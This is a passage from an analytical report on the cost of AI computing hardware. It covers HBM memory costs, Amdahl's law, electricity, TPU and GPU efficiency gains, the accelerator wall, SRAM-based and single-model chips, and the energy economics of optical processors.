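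*FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 model needs about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP when it generates text as when it reads a prompt. The chip start-up MatX puts typical efficiency at about 70% in training and about 10% when models are in use. MatX stands to gain from this contrast, but the worked example also supports it.

Peak speed per dollar therefore predicts the cost of training fairly well but the cost of generating text poorly. Cotra's forecast was about training, so the memory wall weakens it less than one might expect. It still weakens the forecast somewhat, because developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a great deal of text and learns from how well that text scores.

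### What the components cost

A chip's memory costs money whether or not it limits the job. Epoch AI estimated what the components of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost to buy or make. The widest range in the table comes from setting one component's cost at one end of its likely range and all the others at the opposite end.

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2025, widest range |
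|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Spending on components rose from 22 billion dollars in 2024 to 52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about 20 billion of the increase, partly because newer chips carry more of it. HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DRAM roughly halved.

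Some of this reflects how HBM is built. According to Tom's Hardware, it takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, because its extra wiring takes up room, and it sells for about five times as much per bit. Scarcity probably explains some of the rest. In the second half of 2025, the four chip designers bought nearly all the world's HBM, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that they used only about 11% of the most advanced logic capacity. They could get more of that capacity by outbidding phone and PC makers. Memory's share could shrink once new factories open.

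For now, memory's share of component cost is more likely to grow than shrink. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who expect prices to more than double that year. If HBM doubled in price and nothing else changed, memory's share of the late-2025 component cost would rise to 77%.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part matters. The same rule applies to costs. If a component makes up a share p of the cost and becomes s times cheaper, the amount a dollar buys rises by a factor of

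1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The table applies the rule to the late-2025 shares. Its last column converts each gain into years of progress, assuming FLOP per dollar otherwise doubles every 2.5 years.

| Change | Gain per dollar of components | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Logic becomes free | 1.15-fold | 0.5 |
| Memory becomes ten times cheaper | 2.3-fold | 3.0 |
| Both become ten times cheaper | 3.2-fold | 4.2 |

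Under Epoch AI's widest ranges, making logic free would cut the total cost by a factor of 1.10 to 1.23, and lowering memory's price to a tenth would cut it by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. Even if logic and memory both cost nothing, the cost of packaging and the other parts would limit the reduction to a factor of about 4.2.

Buyers might gain less than this because they also pay the seller's margin. Suppose components make up a quarter of a chip's price and memory becomes ten times cheaper. If the seller cuts the price in proportion, the buyer gets the full 2.3-fold gain. If the seller keeps the same dollar profit per chip, the price falls by only 14%.

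The estimates also cover only the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out network switches, host processors, cooling, power supply and buildings, none of which would get cheaper. If chips were half the cost of a data centre, the 2.3-fold gain would shrink to 1.4-fold.

Amdahl's law assumes that the chip stays the same, but engineers often adapt chips to prices, which can loosen the limit. Nvidia is reportedly planning to use memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve in its Rubin Ultra chip because memory has become so expensive (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). *RPU* (2026) proposes a much bigger change, a chip that only runs language models and uses small memory modules. These would cost more per gigabyte than HBM but deliver five times the bandwidth per dollar. That number comes from a cost model, and the modules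 don't exist yet.

Redesigning the chip could also raise the gain from better logic well above 1.15-fold. That figure assumes that logic becomes cheaper while the chip's speed stays the same. If logic instead became ten times faster at the same cost and heat output, the chip would read the 4,096-token prompt in a tenth of the time, since the memory in the example could keep up with arithmetic about 14 times as fast. Generating text for the 256 users would not speed up. A server that had been spending half its time on each job would get 1.8 times as much done.

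Logic makes up only 13% of the component cost, but designers don't simply add more of it, mostly because of heat and because a single piece of silicon can't get much larger than the H100's. So a technology that made logic cheaper, but no cooler or more compact, would change little. These limits matter for optical processors, whose promoters tend to stress energy efficiency.

### Electricity

Saving energy would cut the cost of computing less than the attention it gets suggests. Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment and estimated its total cost at 8.5 billion dollars a year, including the price of the hardware spread over its life. Electricity makes up about 590 million dollars of that, or 7%, on the model's assumptions that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34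 cents per kilowatt-hour. The share would be about 4.5% if the hardware lasted only three years, and about 8% if it lasted seven.

Free electricity would therefore make computation only 7 or 8% cheaper. A more efficient chip would save less, because Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of an AI data centre's peak power. The rest goes to other electronics, cooling and losses.

The calculation changes if the owner can't get more power. Ma and Patterson say that power often limits what a data centre can hold, and getting a bigger grid connection can take years. If GPUs did the same work on half the power, and cooling and losses shrank in proportion to the equipment's total draw, the owner could run about 40% more GPUs on the same connection.

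When a data center's power supply is limited, more efficient chips let its owner run more equipment, which can be worth much more than the saving on the electricity bill. In Epoch AI's model, each megawatt of equipment costs 8.5 million dollars a year, of which electricity is about 0.6 million. If customers pay 30% more than their computation costs, each extra megawatt of equipment earns a profit of about 2.6 million dollars a year, so the owner would pay a lot for efficient chips. The world would get more computation sooner, but a FLOP would cost nearly as much to produce as before.

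### Can software remove the bottleneck?

Programmers have found many ways to use memory less, which is a good reason to doubt that memory will limit AI for long. The most important is batching, although it means that each of the 256 users in the example gets text at less than a third of the speed that a single user would.

Compression also reduces the amount of data to move. Developers often shorten parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4 after training, with little loss of quality, and the chip then has to read only a half or a quarter as much data from memory. But chips also calculate faster on shorter numbers. On the version of Google's TPU that How To Scale Your Model uses as its example, about 240 users have to share each read of the parameters before arithmetic becomes the limit. Shortening the parameters to 8 bits while still calculating in 16 reduces this to 120. If the chip calculates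 in 8 bits as well, the number goes back up to 240, because arithmetic then speeds up as much as reading the parameters does.

Several techniques shrink the KV cache, by more than tenfold in all. The worked example already includes one of them. In Llama 3, groups of eight attention heads (the parts of the model that look back at earlier tokens) share one set of cached results, which makes the cache eight times smaller. *XQuant* (2025) recomputes the cache when the model needs it, using plentiful arithmetic to save scarce bandwidth. Speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so it reads its parameters only once for those tokens.

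Some other savings worsen the balance between calculating and moving data. Many services now store the cache of a prompt they expect to see again, such as the earlier part of a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to process it twice. This saves a lot of money, but it removes work that makes good use of the arithmetic hardware, so chips spend a larger share of their time on work that uses it poorly.

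Sparse models have a similar effect. They divide many of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few. If a model has 16 experts and each token uses two, it does much less arithmetic, but all 16 must still be held in memory. Each expert also processes only an eighth of the tokens, so the server needs eight times as many users to reuse each expert's parameters as often. Ma and Patterson list sparse models among the trends making memory a bigger problem, and *FengHuang* found that they push even prompt reading towards being limited by memory.

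Developers also tend to use up whatever they save. AI agents, for example, keep long histories as they work through long tasks. If each conversation in the worked example grew from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, its cache would grow to 10.7 GB, and only 46 users would fit in the server's memory. The server would then use between 5% and 6% of its peak speed, even counting the extra arithmetic that a long history requires. This memory limit may explain why Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents has grown faster than peak computing capacity, since newer chips have far more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, against 80 GB on the H100.

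## How much have TPUs and other specialised chips gained, and how much is left?

Specialisation has raised the speed of AI hardware far more than better transistors have. Cotra expected it to give a one-time improvement of about sixfold in FLOP per dollar. Buyers may already have much of that gain, because GPUs now use most of the ideas behind Google's TPU.

### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

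For each calculation, an ordinary processor also has to fetch and decode an instruction, fetch the numbers it needs, and store the result. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally gives the example of a small ARM processor that uses about 250 picojoules (pJ) on an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers. The addition itself takes 0.03 pJ of that.

Neural networks repeat the same step so often that most of this work is unnecessary. A systolic array is a grid of small cells that perform only that step. Each cell holds one of the model's parameters. On each clock tick, the cell multiplies its parameter by a number arriving from the left and adds a running total arriving from above. It passes the new total down and the original number to the right.

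Suppose the input rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the parameters are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top row of cells receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one tick later, so that each input arrives with the right running total.

| Tick | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
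| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The answers, (19, 22) and (43, 50), come out at the bottom of the grid. It did eight multiplications but read only four inputs from memory, because two cells used each input. Google's first TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so it uses each input 256 times per read.

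Reusing a number after fetching it saves energy because reading memory takes more energy than arithmetic, even when the memory is on the chip. By Dally's figures, fetching an 8-bit number from a large on-chip memory takes about 12.5 pJ and multiplying it takes 0.2 pJ. If the number is used 256 times, the fetch adds about 0.05 pJ per multiplication. Passing the number to the next cell also takes energy, but not much, because the wire is very short.

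The design also saves chip area. A general processor devotes much of its silicon to guessing which instruction comes next, reordering instructions and keeping copies of recent data. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reported that control circuits took up 2% of the first TPU and arithmetic 30%. The chip needs few instructions because a single one can keep the grid busy for thousands of clock cycles.

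A larger grid isn't always faster. One of Google's models used a 600 by 600 matrix, which the TPU split into nine blocks and processed in 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512 by 512 grid would need only four blocks, with much of the grid unused, but each block would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

### What the first TPU gained

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after estimating that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and had the chip running in data centres 15 months later. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres, using six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural network use at the time.

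| | Intel Haswell | Nvidia K80 (one of its two chips) | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 2.6 × 10¹² (8-bit) | 2.8 × 10¹² (32-bit) | 92 × 10¹² (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 51 GB | 160 GB | 34 GB |
| Average speed on Google's programs, Intel = 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 29 |

The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU, although its peak speed was 33 times as high. Four of the six programs spent most of their time waiting for the TPU's slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's type of memory would have tripled the TPU's speed, while a faster clock would have barely increased it.

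Much of the TPU's advantage in peak speed over the K80 came from number formats. The K80 calculated with 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 27 times as much silicon as an 8-bit integer one. Google's programs also had to answer within about 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to 37% of the speed it could reach with larger batches, and the TPU to 80%. A later GPU that used shorter number formats would have narrowed the gap.

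Google didn't publish what the chips cost, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a stand-in. They found that a server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with K80s. This is good evidence of a large gain, but it doesn't measure cost-effectiveness.

The TPU's lead in peak speed lasted about two years. Nvidia's V100 reached 125 trillion operations per second in 2017 because Nvidia had added its own matrix multiplication circuits.

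### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

The peak speed of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose from about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100 in 2022. In 2023 Dally attributed this thousandfold gain to four factors. In a 2026 lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he extended the comparison to Blackwell, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the 2012 chip.

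| Source of the gain | 2012 to the H100 | 2012 to Blackwell | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16-fold | 32-fold | Partly: 4 bits leave little room |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5-fold | about 13-fold | Hardly |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2-fold | 2-fold | Only if models can lose more parameters |
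| A second large piece of silicon | none | 2-fold | Yes, but the extra silicon costs money |

Shorter numbers help so much because a multiplier works like long multiplication by hand. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter.

The gain from instructions comes from spreading each instruction's overhead over more arithmetic. A GPU uses about 30 pJ to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its numbers, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 pJ. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4 by 4 grids of numbers, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. The arithmetic uses 110 pJ and the overhead is still 30 pJ, so each multiplication and addition uses 2.2 pJ in total instead of 31.5 pJ. Overhead is now about 11% of the energy used, according to Dally, so removing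 the rest would make the chip only about 12% more efficient. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* quotes Dally as saying that GPUs have become "as efficient as dedicated accelerators".

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. It doubles a chip's speed only if developers have retrained their model so that two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. For other models, the H100 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second instead of 4,000 trillion, and the thousandfold gain falls to 500-fold.

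How much of the gain came from shorter numbers and how much from chip design depends partly on how it is counted. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credited shorter numbers with only a fourfold gain, because they shrank from 32 bits to 8, and chip design with a hundredfold gain. Either way, neither can deliver the same gain again, because overhead can't fall below zero and numbers already cut from 32 bits to 4 have only 4 bits left.

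Only better manufacturing brings gains without new design ideas, and those gains have been slow. Dally measured a threefold gain in performance per watt from manufacturing over twelve years, which is about 10% a year, or a doubling every seven or eight years. The fall in transistor costs has also slowed. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chipmaking, estimates that a transistor made at 7 nanometres costs 38% less than one made at 12 nanometres, but that going from 5 to 3 nanometres saves only another 4%.

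Dally's figures are also for speed per chip, and new chips cost more. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times its inflation-adjusted launch price, which is still a 37-fold gain per dollar.

### Are TPUs cheaper than GPUs?

TPUs and GPUs now look very similar on paper. The figures below come from Patel and Singh.

| | Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | Nvidia B200 |
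|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 7.4 TB | 8 TB |
| Power | about 600 W | 1,000 W |

The main difference is power, which matters most to an owner whose data centre can't get more electricity. TPUs appear to be far ahead on price. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, the TPU v6e, an older chip, provided 5.9 times as many bit-operations per second per dollar as an H100, and 2.5 times as many as a GB300.

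But Epoch AI prices the TPU at Google's own cost and the GB300 at what customers pay, so the gap includes Nvidia's profit. To remove that profit, the table shows how the GB300 would score if Nvidia sold it at cost, for several assumed profit margins. An H100 at its market price scores 1. The last column uses the GB300's 16-bit speed, because the GB300's lead over the GB200 comes from arithmetic on very short numbers.

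| Nvidia's margin (share of the price) | GB300 at cost, peak bit-operations | GB300 at cost, 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 7.8 | 5.9 |

The TPU v6e scores 5.9. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been above 70% in recent years, which could explain the entire gap. The TPU does a little better than this comparison implies, because Google's price includes its partners' profit. Still, most of the TPU's apparent advantage probably comes from Google not paying Nvidia's margin, rather than from a chip that does more for what it costs to make.

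An outside buyer may not get that saving. Epoch AI notes that Google and its partner Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs directly to other companies, but its data don't yet include those sales. Amazon's Trainium chips may be a rough guide. At Amazon's own cost, a Trainium2 scores 4.4 on Epoch AI's scale, 2.5 times the score of Nvidia's GB200. According to Patel and Singh, however, Amazon reports that customers who rent its chips get only 30–40% better price-performance than they would from comparable GPUs. For its own use, Amazon reports a 54% lower cost per token. Some of the difference is Amazon's profit, and some is probably the cost of servers and networks, which the chip price excludes.

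Weak software can also erase much of a chip's theoretical advantage. AMD's MI300X sells for 15,000 to 20,000 dollars and has a peak 16-bit speed of 1,307 trillion operations per second, so it appears to offer about twice the H100's price-performance. In a test that Patel and Singh cite, it reached only about 620 trillion. If the H100 reaches 80–90% of its peak on well-tuned matrix multiplication, the MI300X's advantage shrinks to 10–20%.

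Competition from TPUs and Trainium could still make computing cheaper by forcing Nvidia to lower its prices. If Nvidia's margin fell from 70% to 50%, its prices would fall by 40%, and price-performance would rise by two thirds without any change to the chips. This one-time gain would equal about two years of progress at Cotra's rate.

### How short can the numbers get?

Number formats have been the largest single source of gains, so how much is left depends heavily on whether they can shrink further. Epoch AI sees little or no room for that. Dally disagreed in his Singapore lecture, saying that designers could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and hinting that upcoming Nvidia chips would do so. He also conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined".

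Each reduction in precision now takes a lot of effort, as Blackwell's 4-bit format shows. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the chip gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which brings the storage to 4.5 bits per number. Software also clips the rare very large numbers so that the 16 representable values can be closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says clipping makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6.

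He also favours logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. Multiplying two of them requires only an addition, and in a 4-bit format the largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for ordinary floating-point numbers. Adding them is harder, but a chip can postpone most of that work until the end of a long sum. Another of his ideas, arithmetic coding, can compress some data to less than one bit per number. That saves memory and wiring, but a chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

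Energy use on an experimental Nvidia accelerator gives a rough estimate of the possible gain from using fewer bits per number. Arithmetic took about 47% of the energy, and moving numbers around the chip took the rest. Going from 4 bits to 2 would cut the energy for arithmetic to about a quarter and the energy for movement to half, making the chip 2.6 times as efficient. Going from 4 bits to 1 would make it about 6 times as efficient. If cost fell as much as energy, the step to 2 bits would equal about three and a half years of progress at Cotra's rate. Both efficiency estimates assume that models work as well with four or two possible values per number, which is doubtful, particularly for training.

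Shorter numbers would also reduce the amount of HBM a model needs. This may matter more to buyers than the gains in arithmetic, since memory makes up most of the component cost.

The same research group built a test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, while The Next Platform put the H100's generation at about 10 trillion. A product could gain less than this tenfold gap suggests, because the test chip used 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones and half of its inputs were zeros. It also reached its best efficiency at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly. Its clock runs at 152 to 1,760 megahertz, so at the slowest speed a buyer would need nearly twelve times as much silicon to match the chip's top speed. Electricity is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so the savings would not cover the extra silicon.

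### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) makes the best-known argument that the gains from specialisation will run out. A chip designer has a fixed number of transistors and only so many good ways to arrange them for a given task. Once designers have found a nearly optimal arrangement, the chip can improve only if it gets more or better transistors.

To test this, they collected data sheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs and built a model to predict a chip's speed from its size, transistors and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement its transistors would explain. They called this ratio the chip specialisation return and used it to measure how much the designers added.

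| Application | Total improvement | Improvement beyond better transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips, per mm² | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Computer game graphics on GPUs | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold |
| Video decoding chips | up to 64-fold | none for the best chips |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | about 9- to 24-fold | up to 6-fold |

Bitcoin mining is the clearest example of specialised chips bringing a large one-time gain. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the baseline, an ordinary processor. A large part of that gain came from the switch to dedicated chips, and nearly all progress after the switch came from better transistors.

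Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected how far each application could improve with 5-nanometre chips, which they assumed would be the last generation. For neural networks on FPGAs, they expected another 2.1- to 3.4-fold gain in speed.

AI chips did much better than this pattern for several years. The H100 ran 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast per transistor as the P100, a far larger gain from design than graphics or Bitcoin chips had shown. This fits with Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who had expected young fields to keep improving until they matured. Blackwell then brought no gain per transistor at 16 bits, as one would expect if the field is maturing.

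Nvidia specifies its next-generation chip, Rubin, at 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, more than three times as many as the B300, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Like Blackwell, Rubin has two large pieces of silicon for calculating. It uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Nvidia has moved the circuits for its external links onto two separate pieces, which leaves more room for arithmetic. Some of the gain therefore comes from better transistors and some from more silicon, so the increase in peak speed does not show that designers have found a better way to use each transistor.

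One reply to the argument is that neural networks are not a fixed task. A post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, attributes the lack of progress in Bitcoin mining to the fact that miners all compute the same unchanging function. AI developers can change their models to suit the hardware, as they did when they learned to train with 8-bit numbers. Dally said in Singapore that people tend to develop algorithms that run well on Nvidia's GPUs. So the limit can move, though this doesn't show how far.

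Another reply, from *Defying Moore*, is that GPUs still waste silicon. They carry large register files (small, fast stores for numbers in use) and circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need. In the article's simulations, a specialised design called Galileo, made on an older 12-nanometre process, could beat Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. No one has shown this on a finished chip.

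The article's other main result gives some support to the accelerator wall. In its model, moving the same design from 12 to 3 nanometres makes language models run at most 2.9 times as fast, although the transistors take up only a seventh of the area. A smaller process doesn't shorten the time a program spends waiting for memory. The model is fairly reliable. For one language model, it predicted a 2.3-fold speedup between two generations of Nvidia GPUs, and the measured speedup was 2.1-fold.

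The argument about limits is therefore sound, but it has been a poor guide to timing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last generation of chip manufacturing, but TSMC now makes AI chips at 3. Soon after GPT-4's release, Brian argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that engineers had used up the easy gains from specialised hardware and that AI progress was slowing. Since then, Nvidia has introduced 4-bit arithmetic and chips made of two large pieces of silicon, and price-performance has more than doubled. Each gain was hard to foresee and could be made only once, but new ones arrived soon enough to keep price-performance improving.

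### Chips that keep the model on the chip

Most of the chips above still depend on HBM. Groq and Cerebras relied on SRAM instead, which gives enormous bandwidth and very little capacity.

A Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes of data and can read 80 trillion bytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its high-bandwidth memory. Patel and Singh report that running a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 576 of these chips, in nine racks. Together the chips have the peak 16-bit speed of about 110 H100s, although two H100s have enough memory to hold the model. In return, each user gets about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as from an H100.

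Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer of silicon. Its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, as much as 57 H100s, and holds 44 GB of SRAM, whereas 57 H100s come with more than 4,500 GB of HBM. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 140 GB, would need four wafers to fit in SRAM.

Customers are willing to pay for this speed. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and core engineers, in a deal reportedly worth about 20 billion dollars. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028, for more than 10 billion dollars. *脈絡拆解*, a Chinese-language summary of Nvidia's 2026 conference keynote, describes a system in which Groq chips work alongside Rubin GPUs to serve premium customers. Dally said that Blackwell gives a user up to about 250 tokens per second, and that Nvidia hopes to reach 2,500 to 5,000.

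These deals are evidence that speed is valuable, but they don't show that it is cheap to provide. Patel and Singh put Groq's energy use at 1 to 3 joules per token. The eight H100s in the earlier example would use about 0.4 joules per token with 256 users, assuming they reached their theoretical limits and not counting the rest of the server. Chips that consist largely of SRAM also gain little from each new manufacturing process. On-chip memory makes fast answers possible, but it is unlikely to bring back a steady fall in the price of computing.

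### Chips built for one kind of model

Some start-ups specialise further. Etched is designing chips that run only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Taalas goes furthest, building the parameters of a single model into the chip's circuits so that the chip never has to fetch them from memory.

Building the parameters into the chip would help the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example most when it serves few users. With one user, parameters make up 140 of the 141 GB the server reads, so removing them would cut the data read from memory about 100-fold. With 256 users, parameters make up only 140 of 484 GB, because the users' caches take up the rest. Removing the parameters would then cut the time for memory from 18.0 to 12.8 milliseconds, a 1.4-fold gain. Like Groq's approach, built-in parameters help most when a user wants very fast answers,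 and much less when an operator wants the cheapest tokens. The chip would gain more if it could also keep the caches in on-chip memory, but they are large.

It is harder to see what a chip that runs only transformers would save, because overhead on GPUs is already down to about 11% and such a chip needs the same arithmetic and memory. It could leave out circuits that transformers don't use, but Dally argues that such restrictions often gain nothing. A matrix multiplication instruction is specialised but useful for almost any model, while a chip with one version of attention hardwired couldn't run the next version.

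The history of the TPU supports him. In July 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of the work on Google's TPUs, LSTMs (an older type of network for language and speech) made up 29%, and networks for images made up 5%. None of the six benchmark programs was a transformer, because researchers introduced transformers only in 2017. Later TPUs could run transformers because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication, whereas a chip built around LSTMs would have become useless within a few years.

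Transformers also keep changing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, combined a sparse design with a new form of attention that compresses the cache. Dally used it as his example of the "curveballs" chip designers have to expect.

*Defying Moore* estimates that a chip takes about 18 months to develop, so a model could be out of date before its chip is ready, unless the maker can reuse most of the design and change only the part that stores the parameters. A single-model chip's shorter life also makes it more expensive per year of use. If a GPU stays useful for four years and a single-model chip for one, the single-model chip has to do four times as much work that year per dollar of its price to match the GPU on purchase cost.

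## How does an optical processor calculate, and where do its costs come from?

Overhead takes only about 11% of the energy a modern GPU spends on matrix multiplication, so large energy savings require a more efficient way to multiply. An optical processor multiplies with light, which takes almost no energy. Nearly all the energy it uses goes into converting digital numbers into light and converting the results back. Whether it beats a digital chip depends mostly on how much arithmetic it does per conversion.

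### Multiplying and adding with light

A modulator sets the brightness of a beam of light according to an electrical signal. If full brightness stands for 1, a beam at 60% brightness stands for 0.6. Sending that beam through a material that lets half the light through leaves 0.3, which is 0.6 × 0.5. To add, the chip points several beams at one photodetector, which produces a current proportional to the total light that reaches it. If a second beam carries 0.2, the current stands for 0.5. The result is a sum of products, called a dot product, and a matrix multiplication consists of many of these.

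Brightness can't be negative, but the numbers in a neural network can. One remedy is to split every number into a positive and a negative part and do up to four multiplications instead of one. Another is interference. Light is a wave, and a wave shifted by half a cycle can stand for a negative number. When waves of height x and y meet in a coupler (two light channels that run very close together), they leave as (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. A detector measures the square of a wave's height, so subtracting one detector's reading from the other's gives

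(x + y)² ÷ 2 − (x − y)² ÷ 2 = 2xy

For x = 3 and y = −2, the readings are 0.5 and 12.5, and the difference is −12, twice the product. Different colours of light pass through the same coupler without disturbing each other, so twelve pairs of numbers, each in its own colour, can use it at once. The detectors add up all twelve products.

In *The physics of optical computing* (2023), McMahon, a physicist at Cornell University, expects any advantage to come mainly from three properties other than speed. Light can carry far more signals at once than a wire, a device can process many beams side by side, and light loses almost no energy as it passes through. He points out that the difference in speed is small, since signals travel at about 0.4 times the speed of light in a silicon light channel and about 0.2 times in a chip's wires.

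### Three designs

An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of the interferometer's two exits. An interferometer with two incoming beams mixes them in adjustable proportions, and a mesh of many interferometers can apply any matrix to N beams. To load a matrix, software factors it into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, then calculates the delays for each interferometer. The matrix then stays in place, and each new vector needs only a pulse of light.

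A mesh suits a model's parameters, which don't change after training, but not attention, which compares each token with earlier ones by multiplying two matrices newly computed from the text. The mesh would have to load a new matrix each time. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Lightening-Transformer*, put the time to calculate the settings for one 12 by 12 matrix at about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, during which a chip running at 5 GHz would wait 7.5 million clock cycles. Better software would not solve the problem, because the compact devices that usually hold the settings take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to change, or 50 to 50,000 cycles. An ordinary chip could handle attention while the mesh did the rest, but if the ordinary chip's share were a fifth of the original running time, the whole program could speed up fivefold at most.

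A microring weight bank uses tiny loops that each draw one colour out of a passing light channel. Tuning a ring, often with a small heater, sets how much of its colour gets through, so each ring multiplies one number by one parameter. A detector at the end of the row adds up the colours. Rings take up less space than interferometers, but they work with brightness, so at least one of the two numbers can't be negative. Avoiding this limit takes two to four times as much hardware.

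In a time-multiplexed crossbar, fast modulators write both matrices into light on every clock cycle, so neither is stored. One set of beams runs along the rows of a grid and another along the columns, and at each crossing a coupler and two detectors compute a dot product by interference. *Lightening-Transformer* is the leading example. It can switch to new numbers in less than 10 picoseconds, so it handles attention as easily as any other layer. But it has to convert both matrices, whereas a mesh converts only the vector. An 8 by 8 grid with 12 colours does 768 multiply-adds per cycle (8 × 8 × 12) from 192 inputs and produces 64 outputs.

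### Why size matters so much

Multiplying an N by N matrix by a vector takes N² multiply-adds, but only N numbers go in and N come out. For a matrix that stays in place, the energy comes to

energy = N × (read + convert + modulate) + N × (detect + convert + store) + N² × (light + holding a parameter in place)

This is a simplified version of the model in *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The first two terms grow with N and the number of multiply-adds grows with N², so each conversion supports more multiply-adds when the matrix is larger. A digital chip uses energy for every multiply-add, whatever the size of the matrix.

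The worked example uses the converters in *Lightening-Transformer*. Its DAC uses 50 milliwatts for 14 billion conversions per second, or 3.6 pJ each, and its ADC uses 14.8 milliwatts for 10 billion, or 1.5 pJ each. By Dally's figures, reading an 8-bit number from a large on-chip memory takes 12.5 pJ, and the table is based on the assumption that storing one takes the same energy. For the digital chip, Anderson and colleagues assume that Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, uses 0.3 pJ per multiply-add.

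| N | Multiply-adds | Conversions | Conversion energy per multiply-add | With memory access | Digital chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 0.63 pJ | 3.8 pJ | 0.3 pJ |
| 64 | 4,096 | 128 | 0.08 pJ | 0.47 pJ | 0.3 pJ |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.005 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 0.3 pJ |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 20,000 | 0.0005 pJ | 0.003 pJ | 0.3 pJ |

The optical processor breaks even with the digital chip at N = 100 and is a hundred times as efficient at N = 10,000. This comparison understates the optical processor's advantage by omitting the digital chip's memory reads, but overstates it by omitting lasers, modulators, and the circuits that keep the optics in tune.

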